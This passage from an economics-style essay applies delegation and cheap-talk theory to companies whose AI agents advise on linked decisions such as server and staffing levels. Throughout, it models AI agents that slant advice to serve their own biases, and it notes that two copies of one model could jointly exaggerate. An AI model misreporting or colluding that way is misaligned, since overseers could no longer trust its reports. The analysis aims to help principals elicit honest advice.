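The rule they recommend for each decision uses risk much as Kleiner's does, but the risk falls on the biased decision itself, so an agent that asks for more gets a less predictable action. At a bias of 0.3, this guarantees a loss of at most 0.081, compared with 0.090 for the cap, so a company would lose little by using the cap. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also starts from a known upward bias and an unknown distribution, but recommends a set of permitted actions with a gap in it. Related work that assumes the principal knows the average state finds that a single range, or a random choice between ranges, is best. So even for one decision, the best rule depends on exactly what the principal doesn't know.

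*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) studies a principal who knows which action the agent likes best in each state, but not how it compares the others. In the two-website example, she would know that when the ideal is 70 servers for site A and 20 for site B, the agent wants 120 and 70. If she fixes the total at 100, an agent that cares equally about both sites takes 75 and 25, which is close to the ideal. An agent that cares almost only about A takes 100 and 0, and one that cares almost only about B takes 30 and 70. Fixing the total worked well in the earlier calculation because the principal knew that the agent cared equally about both sites.

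Alonso and colleagues show that, for broad classes of uncertainty about the agent's trade-offs, the best delegation set is convex, meaning that any compromise between two permitted combinations is also permitted. If a rule forbids the compromises, the agent has to go to one side, and the principal can't predict which. If she permits them, whatever the agent picks lies between options it might have picked before, so her worst case gets no worse. This counts against Kleiner's curved limit, which forbids some midpoints and relies on exact knowledge of the agent's trade-offs. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, treat the same kind of principal, who knows the distribution of the state but not the agent's trade-offs, as one case of a general method for designing rules under partial knowledge.

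Alonso and colleagues also find that if the agent is aligned on enough of the decisions, the principal should leave it free on all of them. Kleiner's principal instead used the aligned decision against the agent. The difference again seems to come from the trade-offs. A principal who doesn't know these trade-offs can't rule out that restricting the agent on its one biased decision will make it change the decisions it was getting right.

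| | How the states are distributed | What the agent likes best | How the agent trades decisions off | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankel | Known | Unknown | Treats all decisions alike | Ranking, quota or fixed total |
| McGovern and colleagues | Unknown | Known, with equally large biases | Known | A separate rule for each decision |
| Alonso and colleagues | Known or unknown | Known | Unknown | A set that allows compromises |

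These papers address different situations, so their advice doesn't conflict. A company with years of records on its own work that has just changed the model behind its agent is close to Frankel's case and should fix totals or quotas within groups of similar decisions. A company moving a well-tested agent to a new system is in McGovern and colleagues' position and should start with separate caps.

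Whether the agent's biases differ between decisions or are unknown, the company may also not know how the agent trades one decision off against another. The company can easily miss this gap if it tests the agent on one decision at a time, because those tests show what the agent wants but not what it would sacrifice. To find out, the company has to give the agent two decisions with a budget too small for both and see what it cuts.

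## Getting honest advice on the decisions that are kept

Quotas and budgets work because the company commits to them before the agent chooses. On a decision it keeps, the company hears the agent's advice and then does what it thinks best, so a biased agent has a reason to slant that advice. With one decision, this makes the advice coarse, and a large enough bias makes a direct message worthless. If the company keeps every decision and asks the same agent about all of them, the agent can become much more or much less believable, depending on how the decisions are linked.

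The theory assumes that the agent works out how the principal will use its answer. A language model's slant may instead be fixed, in which case the company can measure it on past cases and subtract it. The company can test whether the slant is fixed by telling the agent that it will cut every figure by a tenth. If the agent's figures go up, it is adjusting to how the company uses its advice, and subtracting the slant won't work for long.

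### Asking which needs more

In the two-website example, each site's demand is independent and between 0 and 100 servers, and the agent would rent 50 too many for each. If the principal asks about only one site, the agent always reports high demand, so she learns nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007, *Comparative cheap talk*) showed that she can believe the agent's answer if she instead asks which site needs more.

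If the agent names site A, she expects A's demand to be the larger of two independent draws, which averages 67, and B's to be the smaller, which averages 33. She rents those numbers. If it names B, she rents 33 for A and 67 for B. On the scale from 0 to 1, the agent's losses from the two answers are

- naming A: (2/3 − θ₁ − b₁)² + (1/3 − θ₂ − b₂)²
- naming B: (1/3 − θ₁ − b₁)² + (2/3 − θ₂ − b₂)²

The first minus the second is (2/3)[(θ₂ + b₂) − (θ₁ + b₁)]. With equal biases this is (2/3)(θ₂ − θ₁), so the agent does best by naming the site that needs more, whether it would rent 5 servers too many or 500. Either answer leads to 100 servers in total, so the agent can't exaggerate one site's demand without understating the other's.

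The larger of two such draws has a mean square of 1/2 and a mean of 2/3, so its variance is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18. The smaller has the same variance by symmetry. The principal's summed loss is therefore 1/9, compared with 1/6 if she guesses both numbers. The table compares this loss with the losses from asking about each site separately and from delegating both decisions under the best ceiling on the total.

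| Two decisions, equal biases | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.25 | Loss at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message about each decision | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| A ranking | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| The agent decides under a ceiling on the total | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.083 |

The ranking beats separate messages once the bias exceeds about 0.19. To use the ranking, she doesn't need to know how large the bias is, only that the bias is the same for both sites.

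Rankings become more informative as the list grows. The loss per decision is 1/(6(n + 1)) for n independent decisions, which is 0.056 for two, 0.028 for five and 0.015 for ten. At a bias of 0.1, a ranking beats separate messages when there are at least five decisions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that as the number of independent decisions grows, the principal's payoff per decision approaches what she would get if she knew everything.

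With ten websites, her loss is exactly the same as under Frankel's ranking rule, which assigns a fixed number of servers to each rank. That rule requires her to commit to the numbers, but here she would choose the same ten numbers after hearing an honest ranking, so she can keep the right to decide.

Ranking several decisions can also make advice better than full delegation. With one decision, full delegation beats one round of advice whenever the advice conveys anything. But adding decisions doesn't improve full delegation, because the agent makes the same error on each one. With two decisions, a ranking beats full delegation if the bias is above 0.24, and with ten it does so above 0.12. Delegation within limits still does at least as well as advice, because a principal who can commit could commit to the responses she would have given to the advice.

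The argument does not require squared losses. Chakraborty and Harbaugh assume that both sides gain more from a higher action when the state is higher, and that the decisions are alike in payoffs and in the distribution of states. The states may be correlated, but the principal then learns less from the ranking. If each site's demand is a common part plus a part of its own, even a long ranking reveals only the sites' own parts, so the principal would learn which sites are busier than the others but not whether it is a busy month.

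### When the agent leans towards one decision

Suppose the agent would over-rent by 20 more servers at site A than at site B. If the principal takes its answer at face value and rents 67 servers for the site it names and 33 for the other, the agent names A unless B needs at least 20 more servers than A. It names the wrong site whenever B needs more servers than A but fewer than 20 more, which happens in 1/2 − 0.8²/2 = 0.18 of cases.

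These lies raise the principal's loss only slightly, from 0.111 to 0.123, because the agent misreports only when the two sites need similar numbers. But a principal who knows about the agent's bias won't keep renting 67 and 33. When she hears "A", she splits the servers more evenly, and the agent then names A even more often. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give an equation for the point where both stop adjusting. With a difference in biases of 0.2, the agent names A unless B needs at least 47 more servers. On hearing "A", which happens 86% of the time, the principal rents 55 for A and 45 for B. On hearing "B", she rents 18 and 82. Her loss is 0.133, so she would be better off if she could promise to keep believing the agent.

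A ranking with a built-in handicap of this sort exists for every difference in biases below 0.5. A ranking can also be informative when the agent cares more about one decision than the other, but the more biased the agent is, the closer the decisions have to be in importance to it. If both biases are 0.5, the agent has to care less than three times as much about one decision as about the other. If both biases are 1, the ratio has to be below five thirds.

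An agent that wants as many servers as possible, whatever the demand, is easier to handle. Suppose it values a server for A twice as much as one for B. The principal can ask whether B needs more than 18 servers plus 0.65 for each server A needs. If the answer is no, she rents 61 for A and 28 for B, and if it is yes, she rents 39 and 72. Both outcomes are worth as much to the agent as 75 servers for A, so it has no reason to lie. It also has no reason to answer carefully, so its honesty is less reassuring than that of an agent that prefers to tell the truth.

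Adding a topic on which the agent is extremely biased can even help. An agent with a bias of 0.25 on staffing can't say anything believable in a direct message about staffing alone. Chakraborty and Harbaugh add a second decision, on servers, where the bias is 1. In one equilibrium, the agent effectively reports either a low or a high staffing need. The principal responds to the first with 54 servers and 11 staff, and to the second with 49 servers and 61 staff. The agent therefore gets five fewer servers when it reports a high need. It is so far from getting the servers it wants that those five matter a lot to it, so it reports a high need only when the staff are really needed. The principal learns almost nothing about servers, but her loss on staffing falls by about half.

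With enough independent topics, some pair will be similar enough for the agent to rank credibly. If every bias is 1 and the agent's weights on the topics differ by up to a factor of ten, six topics guarantee that it can say something credible. A principal can usually take the simpler approach of asking the agent to compare similar options. A professor who favours students from his own field can still rank those students honestly against each other. Likewise, the booking company, whose agent may prefer rewriting code to updating libraries, should ask for one ranking of the proposed rewrites and another of the updates.

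A ranking can also become unreliable when the principal has information of its own. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a professor ranks students for an employer who also interviews them. The professor expects the best student to do well in the interview and get a job anyway, so he is tempted to rank a weak student first. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that sorting the candidates into two groups is still credible if there are enough of them. A company that has its own view of the top item on a list should expect its agent to face the same temptation, and may learn more if the agent only sorts the items into a better group and a worse one.

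### Recommendations without an order

Many retained decisions are yes-or-no, and on these the agent may prefer to give vaguer advice than the principal wants. Suppose the company approves a proposed change only if its expected quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.6. The agent wants every change approved. The average quality is 0.5, so without advice the company approves none.

Suppose the agent has three proposals and the company approves any with an expected quality above 0.6. If the agent ranks all three, their expected qualities are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the company approves one. If it names the best two without ordering them, each has an expected quality of 0.625, and the company approves both. Both kinds of answer are credible. The agent prefers to name the pair, but the company gains 0.15 from the full ranking and only 0.05 from the pair, counting quality above 0.6 as its gain.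 With a very long list, the agent could get 80% of its proposals approved by leaving the best ones unordered, though only 40% deserve approval. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this is why some elite schools inflate grades or withhold them from employers. The company should ask for an ordered list and expect the agent to prefer giving unordered recommendations.

If the company has time to check something, it can use the ranking to decide what to check. Ball and Gao (2025) study a principal who faces one yes-or-no decision with several aspects and can inspect one of them. The adviser wants a yes whatever the facts. In some equilibria of their model, the adviser truthfully reveals which aspects are strongest and the principal inspects one of those.

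Suppose a new cloud supplier has a reliability score and a price score, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company should switch if they add up to at least 1.2. An engineer has time to test one. If she picks at random, the other score averages 0.5, so she approves if the score she sees is at least 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. If the agent first tells her which score is higher and she tests that one, the other averages half of it, so she approves only if the tested score is at least 0.8. This happens 36% of the time, and the company's average gain rises from 0.045 to 0.056. An agent that wants the switch approved has a better chance if it points to the higher score, so she can believe it. Testing that score is useful because, if it turns out to be mediocre, she knows the other is lower still.

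### When advice on one decision moves another

In the examples so far, what the agent said about one site changed the principal's view of the other only because the two were being compared. If the decisions share facts, every answer about one also gives the principal information about the other.

Suppose the agent has no bias about support staff but would rent b too many servers. The needs for staff and servers are correlated, so each extra unit of staffing need raises the principal's estimate of the server need by ρ. She asks only about staff, and the agent has only the staffing forecast. If it overstates the need for staff by e, it causes an error of e in staffing and gains ρe in servers. Its loss is e² + (ρe − b)², plus terms it can't affect, and this is smallest at

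e = ρb/(1 + ρ²).

The agent therefore gives staffing advice as though it were biased about staff by that amount. With ρ = 0.5 and a bias of 25 servers, e is 0.1, and the principal gets only the coarse answer "under 30" or "over 30", even though she and the agent agree completely about staffing. If the bias is 62.5 servers or more, e reaches 0.25 and she learns nothing from a direct message about staff. A weak correlation does much less harm. At ρ = 0.1, the agent would have to want at least 250 servers too many before its staffing advice became worthless.

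A payoff link has the same effect even when the facts are unrelated. Suppose the company loses an extra (y₁ − y₂)² when servers and staff don't match. If it learns only the staffing need, it does best to rent one extra server for every three extra units of staffing need, so the agent again has a reason to inflate the staffing forecast.

*On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) studies how far this problem goes when the agent knows everything and can send any message about both decisions. If the agent has an enormous bias toward more servers, it will always choose a message that leads to more servers over one that leads to fewer. All the messages it uses must therefore lead to practically the same number of servers, so it can only reveal things about staffing that don't change the principal's estimate of how many servers are needed.

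How much it can reveal then depends on the relation between the two needs:

- If they are independent, the agent can report the exact staffing need.
- If the expected server need always rises with the staffing need, "high" always means more servers than "low", and the agent can't credibly say either.
- If the server need is highest when the staffing need is either very low or very high, a single dividing line can work. When the upper and lower halves of the staffing range have the same average server need, the agent can say which half the staffing need is in, and no more.

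Levy and Razin's supplement to the paper proves this kind of bound for a broad family of preferences. When the conflict is large enough, the principal almost always takes one of a limited number of actions, and that number depends on how many such dividing lines the distribution allows. Levy and Razin made a broader claim in an earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, that informative advice is possible under a large conflict only by coincidence. The published result limits communication, and in some environments almost none is possible.

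This is compatible with the ranking result, where the size of the bias didn't matter, because the two results vary different things. Chakraborty and Harbaugh start from decisions that are exactly alike and show that advice survives small differences between them. Levy and Razin keep the differences fixed and let the conflict grow. In the ranking example, advice still works when the decisions have somewhat different weights, but the largest ratio of weights at which it works falls from three to five thirds when the bias rises from 0.5 to 1. A company that doesn't know how alike its decisions are should therefore trust a mildly biased agent's rankings more than a strongly biased one's.

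Spillovers can also make advice better. *Essays on Strategic Communication* (Habermacher, 2020) analyses advisers who each know one fact that bears on two decisions. An adviser's honesty depends on its combined bias across both decisions, with each weighted by how strongly the fact affects it. Suppose one unit of a demand forecast changes the right number of servers by 0.8 and the right number of staff by 0.4. If an agent would choose 10 too many servers and 20 too many staff, the two biases add up, and it reports the forecast as a biased adviser would. If it would choose 10 too many servers and 20 too few staff, the biases cancel exactly and it reports the forecast honestly.

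Habermacher also finds that a principal can trust a specialist more than an adviser informed about several areas. A generalist sometimes holds evidence that points in opposite directions and is tempted to pass on only the convenient part. Withholding information that an adviser isn't expected to report can therefore make the adviser more believable. Companies can rarely do this with managers, who pick things up in meetings, but they can easily do it with an AI agent. If the booking company wants to know whether its supplier's disks are slow, it could give a fresh copy of the agent only the disk measurements and no access to the code. The copy may still lean towards blaming the code, but it has less material to support that claim.

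A second adviser can help in a similar way. Suppose an agent is biased about servers and aligned on staffing, and the company gets good server forecasts from somebody else. The agent's staffing report then has less influence on the number of servers, so the agent has less reason to distort it. (Handing the server decision to the agent also removes that reason, at a different cost.)

### Asking two advisers

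*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that a principal with more than one decision to make and more than one informed adviser can usually learn everything the advisers know, however biased they are.

In the simplest case, one adviser is biased only about servers and the other only about staff. The principal asks the first about staff and the second about servers, and ignores anything else they say. The first adviser can't influence the number of servers, which depends only on the second adviser's report. It can influence only the number of staff, on which it agrees with the principal, so it tells the truth. The second adviser tells the truth about servers for the same reason.

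Battaglini's 1999 draft cites the 1977 debate on the US Clean Air Act as a real example. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence on health and the environment and said almost nothing about the economy. Opponents argued almost entirely about jobs. Legislators still learned a good deal from the two sides together.

The method also works when both advisers are biased about both decisions, but the questions become less natural. Suppose adviser 1 wants 10 more servers and 30 more staff than the principal needs, and adviser 2 wants 30 more servers and 10 more staff. The principal asks each for a sum of the two needs, weighted by the other's biases. Adviser 1 reports three times the server need plus the staffing need, and adviser 2 reports the server need plus three times the staffing need. If the true needs are 60 servers and 40 staff, they report 220 and 180, and she solves the two equations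 to recover both needs.

If adviser 1 tries 240 instead, the solution becomes 67.5 servers and 37.5 staff. Adviser 1 gains some servers but loses staff, which it wanted more, so its squared loss rises from 1,000 to 1,062.5. Because adviser 2's answer is fixed, any lie by adviser 1 moves the outcome in a direction in which it gains nothing, away from the best point for everyone.

The advisers must lean in different directions, but how far their wishes are from the principal's doesn't matter here. Battaglini's draft shows that with squared losses, the two advisers couldn't sustain a secret agreement to mislead her, since at least one of them would gain by breaking it. The principal doesn't need to know how strongly each adviser leans, but she does need to know the ratio between each adviser's two biases. If adviser 1 really wanted 20 servers too many instead of 10, it would push the outcome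 to 9 servers too many and 3 staff too few.

A company that consults two AI models will probably get two advisers with similar biases, because developers train models on similar text and reward similar behaviour. Suppose one adviser has a bias of 10 servers and 30 staff, and the other a bias of 11 servers and 30 staff. In theory, this small difference is enough for full honesty, but the principal has to solve two nearly identical equations. If the true needs are 60 servers and 40 staff, the correct reports are 1,860 and 1,800. If the first adviser's report is 10 too high, an error of about half a percent, she ends up with 70 servers and 37 staff. In the earlier example, the same percentage error changes the number of servers by less than half a unit.

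If the biases are exactly parallel, as with two copies of one model, the two questions are the same and the method fails. The principal can still try the simpler rule of believing whichever adviser asks for less. If one tells the truth, the other can't gain by exaggerating. But as Battaglini's draft points out, this rule is vulnerable to collusion. If both exaggerate, neither has a reason to stop, and both prefer the result. Two copies of the same model wouldn't need to communicate to do this, since they would tend to exaggerate alike, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

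Levy and Razin point out in a working paper that Battaglini's result also depends on both advisers knowing exactly the same facts. If adviser 2's server forecast is imperfect and staffing and server needs are correlated, the principal should use adviser 1's staffing report as well when she estimates servers. That gives adviser 1 some influence over the server decision, on which it is biased. If each extra unit of staff it reports adds 0.1 servers to her estimate, an adviser that wants 100 servers too many will overstate the staffing need by about 10.

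Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) raise a different objection in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, that two reports may contradict each other. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst favours education and a right-wing analyst favours the military, so she asks the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education. If they report 60% and 50% of the budget, she knows that at least one of them is wrong but not which, and her response has to deter both from lying.

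Their general result shows that she can deter both analysts, whatever the size of their biases, by giving the whole budget to healthcare, which both would hate. It is hard to believe that she would do this over a small inconsistency. In other cases, no response deters advisers with large biases. For example, two advisers might recommend numbers of servers and staff, each between 0 and 100. If one wants over 50 too many of both and the other wants even slightly too few of either, full honesty is impossible.

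Small biases are less of a problem. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full honesty is always possible in principle if the combined length of the two advisers' biases is at most half the greatest distance between two states. On the server and staff scales, that limit is about 71, and the biases in the worked example have a combined length of 63. But some of these arrangements require the principal to respond drastically to tiny disagreements. If the principal's choice must change only slightly when the two reports differ slightly, full honesty can be impossible even with tiny biases. Ambrus and Takahashi prove this for two decisions whose possible states fill a region with a smooth edge, unless both advisers lean in the same direction. Under mild conditions, advisers who don't lean in exactly opposite directions can still convey some information, however biased they are.

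A second adviser is worth consulting if its biases differ from the first adviser's, and a strongly biased outsider may be more useful than a second model from the same family. The booking company could apply this to its slow page. Its maintenance agent favors rewriting code, so it will tend to blame the code. The current supplier's sales assistant will also blame the code, because otherwise the supplier's disks would be at fault. The two have unrelated interests but the same bias on this question. A rival supplier's engineers would tend to blame the disks, so the company would learn more from asking them, especially if they concede that the code has problems.

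## How handing over one decision changes the advice on the others

Often one agent informs every decision and the principal has no rival adviser to consult, but she can still change which decisions its advice influences. If she delegates the contested decision to the agent or fixes it in advance, the agent may no longer have a reason to slant its advice on the others.

### Five ways to handle two linked decisions

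Suppose next month will be either quiet or busy, with equal odds. A quiet month needs no extra servers or support shifts, and a busy month needs 100 extra of each. On the scale from 0 to 1, the state θ is 0 in a quiet month and 1 in a busy month, and the principal's loss is (y₁ − θ)² for servers plus (y₂ − θ)² for shifts.

The agent knows which kind of month is coming. In either kind, it would rent 60 more servers and schedule 30 more shifts than the principal wants, and it gives shifts a tenth as much weight as servers. Its loss is (y₁ − θ − 0.6)² + 0.1(y₂ − θ − 0.3)².

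Suppose she keeps both decisions, asks the agent about demand and believes the answer. In a busy month it says "busy". In a quiet month it has two possible answers:

- If it says "quiet", it gets no servers and no shifts, and its loss is 0.6² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.369.
- If it says "busy", it gets 100 of each, and its loss is 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.209.

So it always says "busy", and she learns nothing. The agent won't be honest even occasionally, because in a quiet month it prefers any equal number of servers and shifts, up to 100 of each, to none. She does best to choose 50 of each, for a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

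If she delegates both decisions, the agent always goes 60 servers and 30 shifts too high. Her loss is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45.

If she delegates only the servers, the agent rents 60 in a quiet month and 160 in a busy one. This costs her 0.36, more than the 0.25 she would lose by renting 50 every month. But the agent's advice now affects only the shifts. In a quiet month it would like 30 shifts, and 0 is closer to 30 than 100 is, so it says "quiet". In a busy month it would like 130 and says "busy". She gets the shifts exactly right, and her total loss is 0.36. (She could also work out demand from the number of servers, but the agent has no reason to disguise it. It would have to rent 100 more servers than it wants in order to get 100 shifts, when it would rather have none.)

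Finally, she can commit to renting 50 servers whatever the agent tells her, and ask it only about shifts. Her loss on the servers is 0.25, and the advice on shifts is honest for the same reason as before, so her total loss is also 0.25.

| Arrangement | Loss on servers | Loss on shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Agent decides both | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Agent decides servers, advice on shifts | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
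| Agent decides shifts, principal guesses servers | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Servers fixed at 50, advice on shifts | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The fourth row shows what happens if she delegates the shift decision, on which she and the agent nearly agree. It assumes that she chooses the servers without seeing how many shifts the agent has scheduled. Otherwise the agent would schedule shifts partly to influence her choice of servers.

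### Why the fixed number needs commitment

Once the agent has said "quiet", the principal knows that the 50 servers are useless, and cancelling them would reduce her loss by 0.25. After "busy", renting 50 more would reduce it by the same amount, so she has a reason to break her rule every month. If the agent expects her to break it, its advice affects the number of servers again, so it goes back to saying "busy" every month and her loss returns to 0.50.

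A promise is weak protection when both sides can see that she would gain by breaking it. She can do better by arranging matters so that she can't change the number, for example by signing a contract for 50 servers before she asks about shifts. (Early choices can also cause trouble by settling decisions that the principal meant to keep open.)

Delegating also takes some restraint from the principal, since she would like to cancel all 60 servers once she hears "quiet". But reversing a decision that someone else has already carried out is harder than privately changing her mind. Habermacher uses the term "commitment value of delegation" for the better advice that a principal gets by giving up a contested decision.

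How much the agent cares about shifts also matters. If it says "busy" in a quiet month, it gains 0.20 on servers and loses 0.40w on shifts, where w is its weight on shifts. At a weight of 0.1, it gains more than it loses, so it lies. At 0.5 or more, lying brings no net gain, so the agent is honest about everything, and the principal should keep both decisions because she loses nothing by doing so. Before giving up the contested decision, she should therefore find out whether the agent cares enough about the other one to report honestly.

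### When the kept decision gets better advice

Habermacher's *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (2022) studies the same trade-off in a firm with many advisers. The firm has to design two products, and the best design of each depends on two attributes, such as a new technology and customers' tastes. Each attribute affects both products but matters more for one. Every manager has one noisy piece of evidence about each attribute, and everyone knows how each manager is biased on each product. Headquarters first decides who designs each product, and the managers then report privately to whoever is in charge of it.

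Headquarters can gain directly from letting a manager decide about a product if he learns more about it than headquarters would have, perhaps because colleagues with similar views are franker with him. It can also gain indirectly, by receiving better advice about the product it keeps. Indirect gains require managers who disagree with headquarters about one product and agree with it about the other. While headquarters decides both, the managers' large bias on the contested product makes everything they say suspect, which is the problem Levy and Razin identified.

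Habermacher shows that with enough managers of this kind, headquarters should delegate the decision on the contested product and keep the decision on the other, if someone with a modest bias is available to take the contested one. The managers giving advice may be too biased to be given any decision. Headquarters benefits only because their advice no longer influences the decision on the product they feel strongly about.

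Headquarters should keep both decisions when a manager's biases offset each other. Suppose many managers have large biases on both products. A manager who wants one product scaled up and the other scaled down can report honestly when his evidence on both points upwards, since exaggerating would gain him something on one product and lose him about as much on the other. A manager who wants both scaled up can be honest when his evidence is mixed, because a false report would raise one product and lower the other. If headquarters handed over the decision on one product, these managers would have only one bias left to act on, and their advice on the remaining product would no longer be believable.

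### How much bias to tolerate

Habermacher's thesis also gives the largest bias that headquarters should accept in the person who takes over a decision. The square of that bias equals the total reduction in the loss from uncertainty across both decisions. As in the benchmark, the loss from bias is the bias squared, so headquarters should accept the bias as long as the extra information reduces the loss from uncertainty by more than that.

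Suppose that each product depends two-thirds on its main attribute and one-third on the other. If k managers are honest with the person in charge about both attributes, the remaining uncertainty costs

(4/9 + 1/9) / (6(k + 2)),

which is 0.046 with no honest reports, 0.031 with one and 0.015 with four.

Suppose that nobody would be honest with headquarters if it kept the decisions on both products. Handing the first decision to a manager who relies only on his own evidence reduces the loss from uncertainty on that product from 0.046 to 0.031. If nothing else changed, headquarters should accept a manager with a bias of up to 0.12, or 12 servers on a scale of 100. But if four other managers now become honest with headquarters about the second product, the loss there falls from 0.046 to 0.015. The two savings add up to 0.046, so headquarters should accept a bias of up to 0.22, or 22 servers.

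Whether delegation helps depends heavily on the advice headquarters would get without it. If two managers would advise headquarters honestly when it keeps both products, the loss from uncertainty would be 0.023 on each. Delegation then raises the loss on the first product to 0.031 and lowers it on the second to 0.015. These changes cancel, so headquarters shouldn't accept any bias. A principal who already gets good advice on both decisions has little reason to hand one over to get better advice.

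These results assume that headquarters and the manager in charge of the other product don't tell each other what their advisers said. If they did, advice on one product would influence the other again.

The field evidence is indirect. Habermacher cites several studies of multinational companies in which subsidiaries with more authority also passed more knowledge to their sister units. This fits the theory, but a headquarters may also give more authority to subsidiaries that already share what they know. He also cites Dobrajska and colleagues' study of a Fortune 50 firm. That study linked shared information to less delegation and attributed this to monitoring being easier.

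### What separate decision-makers fail to learn

The discussion so far has assumed that the advisers already have their evidence. Often someone has to gather it first, and Habermacher shows that splitting the decisions can weaken the incentive to do so.

In the two-product firm, an adviser who reports to headquarters can improve both designs with one piece of evidence. If each product has its own manager and only one of them finds the adviser credible, the same evidence improves only one design. The adviser therefore gains less from finding it, and gains especially little from studying the attribute that matters less for that manager's product.

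Suppose that investigating one attribute lowers an adviser's payoff by 0.002, in the same units as the losses, and that the products again depend two-thirds on their main attribute. If headquarters keeps both products, up to five advisers will investigate each attribute, and headquarters can use every report for both designs. If the products go to separate managers and each adviser speaks to only one of them, a manager can expect at most four reports on his product's main attribute and one on the other. The firm may investigate just as much overall, but no manager receives all the reports. The loss from uncertainty on each product rises from 0.013 to 0.019, before counting the managers' own biases.

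Habermacher finds the same pattern when headquarters doesn't know the advisers' biases in advance. As long as somebody finds it worthwhile to investigate, each separate manager can expect fewer reports than headquarters would get, and a larger share of them are about the attribute that matters most for his own product. The difference disappears only if the products have no attributes in common. The journal version, *Authority and Specialization Under Informational Interdependence* (2025), keeps this conclusion and describes such managers as liable to "lose perspective".

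An AI agent that controls only the servers could have the same weakness. It might read traffic forecasts carefully and never open the customer complaints, even though a surge in complaints would also help predict traffic. Unlike the firm in the model, a company can instruct the agent to read both sources and can check its logs to see whether it did. But the company first has to notice that the complaints are relevant to both decisions, and the information column in the table of links is there to help it do that.

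### Binding oneself on one decision

When the principal committed to renting 50 servers, that number did not depend on the agent's advice. She can do better by committing to rent 8 servers if the agent says "quiet" and 108 if it says "busy", and then scheduling shifts as she thinks best. In a quiet month, the agent's loss from telling the truth is 0.52² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.279. Its loss from lying is 0.48² + 0.1 × 0.7², which is also 0.279, so it has no reason to lie. In a busy month, it strongly prefers to tell the truth. The principal always rents eight servers too many but schedules shifts exactly right, so her loss is 0.0064 instead of 0.25.

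This in effect lets the agent choose between two permitted numbers of servers, so it is another case where limited delegation beats both full freedom and advice. It works unusually well here because there are only two kinds of month and, in a quiet month, 108 servers score nearly as badly as 8 on the agent's objective.

*Multi-dimensional communication with limited commitment*, a preliminary draft by Moroni, studies this kind of rule in general. A principal faces several decisions and can commit in advance on only one, by announcing how it will depend on what the agent says. On the others, she does whatever looks best after hearing the agent. Moroni proves that if the principal and agent disagree strongly enough about the committed decision, the principal can learn everything relevant to the other decisions. As the disagreement grows, she gives up less to learn it, and her action on the committed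 decision approaches the one she would choose without any information.

In one of Moroni's examples, a regulator sets a company's prices in one large market and two small ones. The company's costs in the large market are known to be zero. In each small market, its cost per unit is either 0 or 1, and only the company knows which. The regulator wants every price to equal cost. She can commit in advance to a rule for the large market, but in the small markets she always sets the price at what she believes the cost to be.

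Suppose demand falls to zero at a price of 3 in the small markets and 20 in the large one, and a one-unit price change has the same effect on sales everywhere. In a small market where its cost is 0, the company would like a price of 1.5. It therefore prefers a price of 1 to a price of 0 and always claims its cost is 1. In the large market, it would like a price of 10, and the regulator wants 0.

The regulator announces that the price in the large market will be 0 if the company reports high costs in both small markets, about 0.10 if it reports a low cost in one, and about 0.20 if it reports low costs in both. The company wants a much higher price in the large market, so an extra 0.10 there is worth as much to it as lying about its cost in a small market. It therefore reports its costs truthfully, and the regulator sets exactly the right prices in the small markets. If demand in the large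 market fell to zero at a price of 6 instead of 20, the company would have less to gain from each small price increase there, and the regulator would have to allow prices of 0.35 and 0.76 to get the same honesty.

The principal learns the facts about the other decisions, but she may not make good use of the facts about the committed decision. If the booking agent wanted 200 servers too many instead of 60, the best rule would be roughly 49 servers for "quiet" and 51 for "busy". She would still get the shifts exactly right, but her loss on servers would be 0.24, nearly as much as if she had guessed.

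Moroni assumes squared losses, a limited number of possible states and a principal who knows the agent's preferences. If the company misjudges how much the agent values an extra server or an extra hour, the concession may be too small to keep the agent honest, or so large that the agent lies in the other direction.

### Which decision should leave the principal's hands

Dessein's result supports delegating a single decision when the two sides roughly agree. In Habermacher's model, the principal delegates the decision on which she and her advisers disagree most and keeps the one on which they agree. The recommendations differ because delegation serves a different purpose in each case.

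When the principal and the agent agree about a decision, she can get honest advice on it, so she loses little whether she delegates it or keeps it. Delegating it mainly saves her time. That advice becomes unreliable if she also uses it for a decision they disagree about. She can keep the advice reliable by delegating the contested decision, making it in advance or committing to a rule for it.

Dessein's comparison still helps her choose among these options. In the example, the agent's server bias is 60, so delegating the servers gives her a loss of 0.36. Fixing the number gives a loss of 0.25, so she should fix it. If the bias were 40, delegating the servers would give a loss of only 0.16, but she wouldn't need to delegate them because the agent would then be honest about both decisions. In the richer model of the two-product firm, advice can fail at biases that are still small enough for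 delegation to beat guessing, and handing over the contested decision then makes sense.

She can also delegate the decision she and the agent agree on and guess the contested one. If the agent had no bias about shifts, her loss would be 0.25, the same as with the fixed number and honest advice. She wouldn't have to resist acting on advice, because she wouldn't ask for any. But she would have to rent the servers before looking at the agent's schedule, which can be hard when both numbers appear on the same screen.

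### One agent reporting to two departments

Large organisations often split linked decisions between departments, so an agent has to advise two people who each control one decision. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked when such an adviser is more honest in public, where both hear the same statement, and when in private.

In a model with two possible states, an adviser speaks to two audiences, each of which chooses between two actions. In private, an audience can believe the adviser only if honesty benefits the adviser in both states. In public, the audiences can believe the adviser if the combined effect of honesty on their choices benefits the adviser in both states, so a gain with one audience can make up for a loss with the other.

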